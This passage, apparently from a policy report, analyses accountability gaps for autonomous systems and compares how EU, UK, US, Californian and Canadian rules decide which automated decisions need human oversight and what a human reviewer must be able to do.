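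A supervisor may close one of these gaps and leave another open. A caseworker who checked every stopped payment might notice a duplicated wage record but still not know why the agency chose its income limit. A gap may also be closed without a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can fairly take the blame if it unlawfully kills civilians. On this view, the commander's knowledge before the attack can justify blame even if nobody supervises the weapon during it.

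### Philosophers who deny or shrink the gap

The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. Himmelreich (2019) rejects that assumption. The officer in the bombing example did not choose the target but could have kept the aircraft on the ground. More broadly, Himmelreich aims to defend the idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

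*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) also denies that there are gaps. It argues that some harms are nobody's fault, and that blame for the rest is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the more serious problem is whether people build machines that keep risk at a morally acceptable level.

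Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that such gaps may exist but asks when they occur. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not control or predict the vehicle's behaviour on the road, but she is plainly to blame for her lack of care. Anyone who uses a machine maliciously is likewise to blame. Gaps can therefore arise only when everyone has taken due care, and Königs finds that nobody has specified which of those cases are gaps caused by the machine's autonomy.

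Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps would matter much, because careless people would still deserve blame and so everyone would still have a reason to be careful. In war, he argues, an army can spare civilians, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available whether or not anyone is responsible for each death. Sparrow believes that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. Königs answers that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons.

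Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody can coherently accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it. That may be right about what the words mean, but Königs could call his cases blameless accidents instead. His restriction on when gaps arise would still stand, and it is hard to reject.

Holding people accountable for taking due care leaves open what due care means. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare failures of autonomous machines to the collapse of a bridge, where society accepts that nobody is to blame if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because AI has no settled standards of care like those for bridges. Leaving engineers to set the standard could also let them excuse themselves. Someone outside the project therefore has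 to examine how people designed, tested and used the machine, which is a form of oversight even if nobody watches the machine at work.

International law can also hold a state responsible without identifying an individual culprit. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) distinguishes state responsibility from the criminal responsibility of individuals. Prosecutors who charge someone with a war crime must prove a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A state is responsible for breaches of the laws of war by any of its agents, so it could be held accountable for an attack even if no single person deserved punishment. However, it may be hard to establish that an unintended harm was a breach at all.

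### Paying without being at fault

Strict liability is a more direct test of whether oversight is necessary, because it requires a person or company to pay for harm even if they were not careless. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes victims who can find nobody to blame or ask for compensation. Strict liability gives them at least someone to ask for compensation. Matthias himself noted that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

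The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after it is sold affects it.

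If the galloping robot dog went on sale in the EU in 2027 and injured a child, the child's family could claim against the manufacturer even though nobody was supervising the dog. The manufacturer could not defend itself merely by saying that the dog had taught itself to gallop. It could still try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which the directive generally allows as a defence. If accountability meant only paying for harm, this case would show that it does not require supervision.

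The usual reply is that compensation does not explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that knowing who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. A rich company may treat damages as a cost of doing business, and liability does not cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm. In Bovens's terms, a company that only pays faces a consequence without giving an account of its conduct. The manufacturer could settle the day after the accident without the family ever learning why the dog started to gallop.

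People who are harmed may be owed an explanation even if nobody was at fault. Kiener (2024) uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck to illustrate what he calls strict moral answerability, a duty to answer for harm even without fault. If the driver has such a duty, the manufacturer of the robot dog may have one too, and paying compensation would not fulfil it.

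The reply is less convincing once a claim reaches court, because a court is a forum. If the family presents a plausible case, the directive allows the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The threat of losing therefore pressures the manufacturer to explain itself, though it can still pay and keep its records private. The court also considers a narrower question than Bovens's. It decides whether the dog was as safe as people are entitled to expect, which may reveal little about who approved the learning software or why.

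Some victims would get neither money nor an explanation this way. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so the family whose housing benefit stopped could not use it to recover the payment.

Strict liability is therefore a poor substitute for accountability, but this objection does not show that someone has to supervise the machine. Suppose the dog records every change to its walk. After the accident, an engineer uses the record to explain to the court how the dog learned to gallop, and the head of the product team explains why the company set no speed limit. The company has then accounted for its conduct to a forum that can impose consequences, although nobody was watching the dog.

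If oversight includes audits after the event, the engineer's examination of the record counts as oversight, and the claim that accountability requires oversight is true almost by definition. The claim is false if oversight means that a person monitors the machine or approves its decisions as it works.

### The moral crumple zone

The claim that human oversight is sufficient for accountability is harder to defend. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. These operators take the blame when a system over which they had little control fails, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

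One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who normally left most of the flying to automation, had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but a verdict of pilot error leaves out the people who designed the handover and those who decided how much manual flying pilots should practise. Some writers see a similar pattern in the response to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

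A moral crumple zone can look like successful accountability because there is a person to question, a forum passes judgement and someone suffers the consequences. But the forum may then stop asking questions, so nobody with power over the design has to explain anything. A badly placed overseer can therefore be worse for accountability than none, because without an operator the forum would have had to start with the organisation.

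### Oversight in name only

Organisations also have reasons to advertise human involvement that achieves very little. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how well they treat the environment. They mainly criticise the phrase "human in the loop". In early robotics, the loop carried information from sensors to a controller and commands back to the machine, and a person could be part of it. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" merely receives information. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase blurs this difference, so a person who only receives information may sound like one who has control.

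EU data protection law has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to involve a person, since doing so may let them avoid those rules. The people affected may then find out very little about what that person did. Wilson and colleagues see the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn. They draw on Ben Green's argument that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms.

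Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how common humanwashing is. The objection to the metaphor is also slightly overstated, because the program would be part of a real loop if the welfare agency counted how often clerks restored a stopped payment and adjusted the program in response. But Wilson and colleagues are right that the label alone is uninformative. A forum needs to know who the person was, what they could see, when they could intervene and whether intervening would have changed anything.

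Some engineers want to settle such questions before they build a system. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose a table in which analysts record what the software does, what role each person has, where gaps in responsibility might arise and what oversight would prevent them. In a small study, experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than those from an established method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and the study assessed only the documents, not whether anyone could answer for a failure once the software was in use.

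### Responsibility for a crash nobody could prevent

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a simulated delivery drone to test how much choice overseers must have before they feel responsible. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each video then stopped and showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

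The researchers simulated an AI assistant that controlled which actions participants could choose. One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, the assistant greyed out supposedly unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was available to every group. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, including some that looked plausible. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

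Participants with only one available action rated themselves as significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Having only one action also affected how far participants thought they had caused the crash and how well they understood it. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI itself, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

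Participants made the right choice more often and more quickly when the assistant gave them only one option than those in any other group did. Narrowing the options to four or two produced no detectable improvement. Participants with one option could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight when the safest design leaves the overseer with no real responsibility.

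In the last round, participants with two or more options felt more responsible than those with one, although none of them could have prevented the crash. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on having a choice, whether or not it could have changed the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make people feel in control without giving them any real control.

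The experiment used a simulation with no real consequences, and probably few of the participants had experience with drones. It also measured how responsible overseers felt, not how much a court or a victim would blame them, so it did not directly test whether they would become moral crumple zones. But it suggests that overseers' willingness to accept responsibility is poor evidence that they have control.

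A person or organisation can be accountable for an autonomous system that nobody supervises as it runs if two conditions are met. They must have had real power over its design or use, and they must be required to explain how they used that power, with adequate evidence, to a forum that can impose consequences. Human oversight helps when it provides some of that power or evidence, but appointing an overseer is not enough to make anyone accountable.

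## Which decisions are consequential enough to need oversight?

Lawmakers limit the duty of human oversight to automated decisions with serious consequences, because a duty covering every decision would require a public agency to have staff check how its software sorts the post. They identify consequential decisions in three main ways. The EU's AI Act lists particular uses of AI. The EU's data protection law and California's privacy rules use a decision's effect on the person concerned. Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire and imposes stricter duties on those with higher scores. The US federal government uses both a list and a test of effect.

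The welfare agency from the invented case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that, after wrongly stopping a family's housing benefit, the agency buys a machine-learning tool that ranks claims by their estimated likelihood of fraud. Every Monday, investigators ask the top fifty claimants for bank statements and decide whether to keep paying them. The tool never stops a payment itself, but a claimant ranked 12th is investigated and one ranked 4,000th is not.

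### The EU's list of uses

The AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems include human oversight. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III.

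In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. AI that serves only to assist users, optimise performance or add convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Matthias's robot dog galloped to save battery power, which is a kind of optimisation. But a fault in the software that controls its walk could injure a child, so that software would probably still be a safety component. It would be high-risk only if the dog were a type of product that needs outside assessment. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028.

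Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specified uses within each area count. In essential services, these include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls.

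The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads these entries. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of an adopted text in early December 2026, so the details may still change.

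A list gives a fairly quick answer, but some of its boundaries are hard to justify by the harm at stake. The Commission's list of essential public benefits includes housing benefit but excludes tax relief, because tax relief is not a benefit or service "as such", even though a family could lose the same amount of money either way. The insurance entry covers life and health policies but not car or home insurance, and the credit entry covers mortgages but not holiday loans.

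The fraud-ranking tool is high-risk. The European Commission gives an almost identical example, a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a human case handler. It considers that system high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, and so affects whether people get the benefit.

The Act would not require anyone to oversee similar software if a bank used it to look for forged income statements in loan applications. The credit entry makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, and the Commission applies it even where the bank also uses the results to assess creditworthiness, as long as detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. The benefits entry has no such exception. People who claim benefits typically depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority, which is a reason for stricter treatment.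 But a wrongly flagged loan applicant may also lose a home.

### Exemptions and profiling

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, has to show that the system meets one of four conditions:

- **A narrow procedural task.** Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for meets this condition, and so does software that detects duplicate records.
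- **Improving finished human work.** A program may polish the wording of a promotion report after the manager has settled the rating.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A program may point out that a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern, provided it does not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task.** Translating a benefit application before an official assesses it is one example.

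The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. A tool that scores or ranks cases makes a value judgement, so its task is not merely procedural. If it evaluates a particular case or makes a recommendation about it, its task is not merely preparatory either. A chatbot can be exempt if it tells a case handler how old an applicant is, but not if it answers legal questions about whether that applicant qualifies.

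A program that only marked identical wage entries for the welfare agency could fall under the exemption for finding duplicates, and it could have prevented the family from losing its payment. If the same program also decided who remained eligible, it would be high-risk. That distinction seems right, since marking a duplicate leaves the decision about the benefit to someone else.

The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. The Act uses the definition in EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. Simply classifying people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs tool that assesses the risk of a shipment from its route and contents does not profile people, because it evaluates goods. The fraud-ranking tool uses information about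 claimants to predict how they have behaved, so it would be high-risk even if it met one of the four conditions.

The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, enter the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The July 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. An authority can therefore find out which systems providers claim are exempt, but it might not examine a claim until something has gone wrong.

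### Human involvement and linked systems

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the high-risk class by having an employee confirm each result. The Commission reasons that a system's purpose determines its class, and human involvement does not change that purpose. In its view, the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt them from the class. This removes one incentive for the humanwashing that Wilson and colleagues describe, since an organisation gains nothing under this part of the Act by exaggerating the role of its staff.

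The draft does let a provider cite human involvement for one purpose, which is to argue that a system's task is only procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. For example, the Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must read the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But busy officials may come to rely on the summary, and an omission could then decide a claim. The exemption therefore depends on officials reading the reports, which the provider cannot guarantee.

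The Commission also wants to stop providers from dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose the agency bought one module to read claim forms, another to match them with wage records and a third to put the results in order. The first two might be exempt on their own. But if the modules' combined output materially influences decisions about individual claims, the Commission treats all three as one high-risk system. It applies the same principle to agentic systems, in which several AI agents coordinate a chain of actions. A module is exempt only if it is separable and does not feed results into the examination of a case.

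If each supplier can describe its own part as trivial, a forum trying to hold someone accountable may find that nobody classified the whole, which is an instance of the problem of many hands. Judging the parts together makes it harder for all the suppliers to make that claim, though the draft's general principle does not settle which of them must answer for the combination.

### When the EU's rules begin to apply

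The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The July 2026 amendment postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

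Systems already in use get more time. If the agency starts using its ranking tool before 2 December 2027, the tool's provider and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply, because the tool is intended for a public authority. A private company's system that is on the market before the relevant date does not have to comply until someone significantly changes its design, and the company may keep selling new units of the same model. A bank could therefore score loan applicants for years with an old system that the Act would class as high-risk if it were new.

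### Tests of effect

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and does not mention AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that meets two separate conditions: it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, for instance where a national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

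The EU's data protection authorities explained the threshold in guidelines they revised in 2018. A legal effect changes someone's legal rights or status, and one of their examples is the denial of housing benefit. A similarly significant effect is harder to define. The authorities look for a serious influence on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, a prolonged or permanent impact, or, in the most extreme cases, exclusion or discrimination. Refusing credit or turning down a job applicant can qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, though it might if a company repeatedly showed expensive loans to someone it knew to be in debt.

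This test can adapt to cases that nobody thought to list and can take account of how vulnerable a person is, but it is less predictable. A two-week payment delay may inconvenience one household and cause another to miss its rent, and the agency often will not know which is which when it designs the system.

California's rules on automated decision-making limit the uncertainty by defining a "significant decision" as one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, dropped insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from an earlier draft. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they bind for-profit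 businesses, not public agencies.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines "high-impact" AI for US federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to important government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, though they can rebut the presumption in a particular case. As in the Commission's draft, human oversight of the decision does not by itself take a system out of the category.

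"Principal basis" is the hardest part of this definition to apply. An agency can always point to other information in the file. An output might also be the main reason for starting an inquiry but only a minor reason for its result, so whether it is the principal basis depends on which of the two counts as the decision.

### Canada's graded score

Most of the tests so far place a decision either inside or outside a rule's scope. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government has applied to its own departments since 2020, uses four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III decisions have high impacts that are difficult to reverse and continue for some time, and level IV decisions have very high impacts that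 are irreversible and permanent.

A department finds a system's level by answering a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. Each answer adds points for risk. A total of up to 25% of the maximum means level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, while the system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels.

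Canada's method deducts 15% from a system's risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk. A system at 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where nobody has to make the final decision. Allowing staff to override the system is one of the measures that can earn points. The method therefore gives some credit for a human safeguard when it sets the level, which the Commission refuses to do when it sets the class.

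A graded score lets a department automate a minor decision without supervising it as closely as a decision to remove someone from the country. Its weakness is that the officials who want the system also answer the questions that determine the score, and a difference of a few points can decide whether a person has to be involved.

### One ranking tool under five rules

No single jurisdiction applies all these rules, so the comparison has to assume that, in each one, an agency covered by the local rules buys the same tool.

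| Rule | Is the ranking tool above the line? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, it is high-risk | Very little, since it evaluates claimants for a public benefit |
| GDPR Article 22 | Uncertain | Whether a high rank delays payment, and how closely officials follow it |
| California | No | Nothing about the tool, since public agencies and public benefits are outside the rules |
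| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably | Whether the rank is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
| Canada's directive | Covered, probably at level II or III | The department's answers about severity, reversibility and safeguards |

The answer is least certain under the GDPR because it depends on how the agency uses the ranking. If payments continue while investigators check the bank statements, a claimant might struggle to show that being selected was as significant as losing a legal right. If the agency suspends payment to everyone in the top fifty, the ranking immediately affects a legal entitlement. The agency could still argue that an investigator makes the final decision in each case. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision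 if the lender draws strongly on it.

Canada's directive applies to the tool more easily, because it covers assessments that feed into an official decision as well as the decision itself. How much oversight it requires depends on the tool's impact. An agency that keeps paying during the check can plausibly describe the impact as moderate and reversible. That description would be harder to defend if the agency suspended payments to poor households, and if the impact were rated level III, a person would have to make the final decision.

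The results are almost the reverse for the program that stopped the family's payment. It added up reported wages and compared the total with a limit that people had set. The program would probably fall outside the AI Act, which applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system does this. The program would probably also fall outside the US memorandum, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The GDPR would cover it because the program ended a housing benefit without any official looking at the file. Canada's directive would also cover it, because it applies to any system used for such decisions, however simple.

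Laws about AI are therefore most likely to miss the software that did the most harm in this case. Whether a program learned its rule or an official wrote it makes no difference to accountability, because in either case someone chose to apply the rule without review and the family needs an explanation. The GDPR and the Canadian directive define their scope better on this point.

### Harms the tests capture badly

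An explanation is more useful to the person harmed when the harm can be reversed. The agency can repay a month's benefit, but it cannot easily undo an eviction that resulted from the missed payment. The AI Act treats both as outcomes of the same listed use and distinguishes little further within the high-risk class. The GDPR guidelines mention permanent impact as only one sign of significance. Canada's levels refer to reversibility directly, but the questionnaire adds up the points, so low scores elsewhere can offset an irreversible effect. Verdiesen's armed drone had a similar fault when it averaged its confidence scores. A separate rule requiring a human decision for any irreversible effect, whatever the total score, would avoid this.

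Existing rules may not cover small harms to large numbers of people. Suppose a lender's pricing software wrongly adds 0.1 percentage points to the interest on two million loans of €10,000 each. Each borrower loses about €10 a year, and together they lose €20 million. A borrower would struggle to show that €10 is a significant effect under the GDPR, and California's definition concerns whether someone gets a loan, not what it costs. The AI Act wouldn't cover the error either if the software only sets prices, because the Commission places pricing outside the credit entry unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness.

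A list of high-risk uses can do better when it includes the use in question. The Commission reads the benefits entry as covering the amount of a benefit as well as the right to receive it. An AI system that took €3 a month from each of two million households would therefore be high-risk, even though each loss was small. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, the Act requires it to weigh how many people the harm could reach and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Those criteria influence the list but do not help with a harmful system whose use is not on it. For such a system, a forum would need totals across all its decisions, which an individual complaint seldom reveals.

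Under the AI Act, the provider classifies a system by its intended purpose before selling it. This works for a tool built to rank benefit claims, but less well for a general-purpose agent, whose uses can change after the sale. A clerk who has been using the agent to draft letters might give it a folder of benefit claims and ask which ones look suspicious, a use its developer may never have considered.

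In the draft, the European Commission holds providers to everything they say about the product. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them. If the provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses and the agency still uses the agent to rank claims, the agency may take on a provider's legal duties because it has changed the system's purpose.

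This at least identifies someone to answer for the ranking. But it could make many general-purpose products high-risk, with the duties that follow, or lead providers to write careful exclusions that users ignore. A clerk could also make the agency the provider of a high-risk system without any manager knowing. A test of effect avoids some of these problems because it applies to each decision when someone makes it. But to use this test in advance, the agency or the agent would have to notice that a routine request had become consequential, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not do so reliably.

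### Weapons

None of these civilian tests settles the case that prompted the argument for comprehensive oversight. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US memorandum excludes national security systems. The armed drone that fired on three people behind a rock would not be high-risk under the Act, although few decisions are more consequential or harder to reverse than the decision to fire.

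States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting international rules, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Until states agree on rules, the general laws of war and each country's own procedures determine how much human oversight these weapons receive.

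## What must a human reviewer be able to do?

Putting a person in charge of a high-consequence decision achieves little if that person cannot influence it. The EU's AI Act lists the abilities an overseer must have. Under data protection law in the EU and the UK, by contrast, a decision counts as automated unless a person was involved enough in making it.

A loan officer at a hypothetical bank shows how these rules work. An AI tool reads each personal loan application, estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay, and recommends approval or refusal. The officer can confirm the recommendation with one click, but if she reverses it, she has to write a report for her manager. Her target is 80 files a day. The tool is high-risk under the AI Act because it assesses people's creditworthiness.

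### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the design must enable the overseer to do:

- **Understand the system.** The overseer must know its relevant capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. The loan officer might need to know that the tool learned mostly from salaried employees and is less reliable for the self-employed.
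- **Stay aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. The Act mentions it particularly for systems that make recommendations, as the loan tool does.
- **Interpret the output.** A score of 12 could mean a 12% chance of default or a place among the safest 12% of applicants, and the officer must know which.
- **Override it.** She must be able to disregard or reverse a recommendation, or decide not to use the tool at all in a particular case.
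- **Stop the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. For a loan tool, this could mean that new applications wait for a person instead of receiving automatic refusals.

These abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system need not provide all of them to the same degree. The second, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest, since experiments suggest that an officer can know about the bias and still give in to it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask why the list names this bias and ignores other psychological problems, such as exhaustion. They also point out that the list never mentions the system's inputs. An officer could interpret a score correctly and still miss that it rests on an incomplete wage record. The family lost its housing benefit because of this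 kind of error.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person would accept one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 25. If the second person accepts whatever the first accepts, the rate stays at one in five.

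The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the second check where an error could do some of the most serious harm.

### What the provider and the deployer each owe

The Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. Before selling the system, the provider must identify suitable oversight measures, building some into the product where technically feasible and leaving others for the deployer to carry out. The loan tool's provider could, for example, disable the "confirm" button until the officer has opened the applicant's income records. It could also tell the bank how many files a reviewer can reasonably handle in a day.

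Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The bank must therefore choose the officer, train her and let her overrule the tool. The Act doesn't limit how many applications she can be given, but the bank would struggle to argue that she has the necessary support if she doesn't have time to read them.

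This division can leave a gap, because the provider can show that its tool allows a careful review, and the bank can show that it appointed a qualified officer, even if no careful review ever takes place. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises a related problem, the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a flaw in the scoring model that is probably the provider, but for the target of 80 files it is the bank.

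### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a person's involvement can take a decision outside it, but only if that involvement is real. According to a 2019 summary of the European guidance by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They must also weigh and interpret it, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

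Uber had no such review, according to the Dutch data protection authority. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how the company's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when they have major consequences. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

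A decision is harder to classify when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, as in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the data it used and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so the applicant went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

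The EU's Court of Justice rejected the credit agency SCHUFA's claim that it made no decisions, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise be left unprotected, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

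The judgment does not directly cover a bank that builds its own tool, since no separate agency is involved. But its reasoning weakens the position of any organisation that relies on a human's final click to show that a person made the decision. If the loan officer confirms nearly every refusal, her click is little evidence that she decided the outcome.

Later rulings concern what the person affected can find out. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result. A company that relies on trade secrets must let an authority or court weigh them against the person's rights. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes four German cases about how much SCHUFA must disclose. Germany's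 Federal Court of Justice decided them in October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of secrecy and held that it must explain how it weighs each type of data. They also found that six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers, and sent the four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing.

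Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of situations in which organisations may automate significant decisions. Member states agreed their position on the wider package of GDPR changes on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing article applies in the meantime.

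### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR apply only to decisions taken on or after 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

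An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes intervention, which is a review that someone can request after the decision, from involvement, which is part of taking it. A bank that lets its tool refuse loans automatically must offer intervention, but these safeguards do not apply if an officer is meaningfully involved in every refusal.

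The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, gives criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

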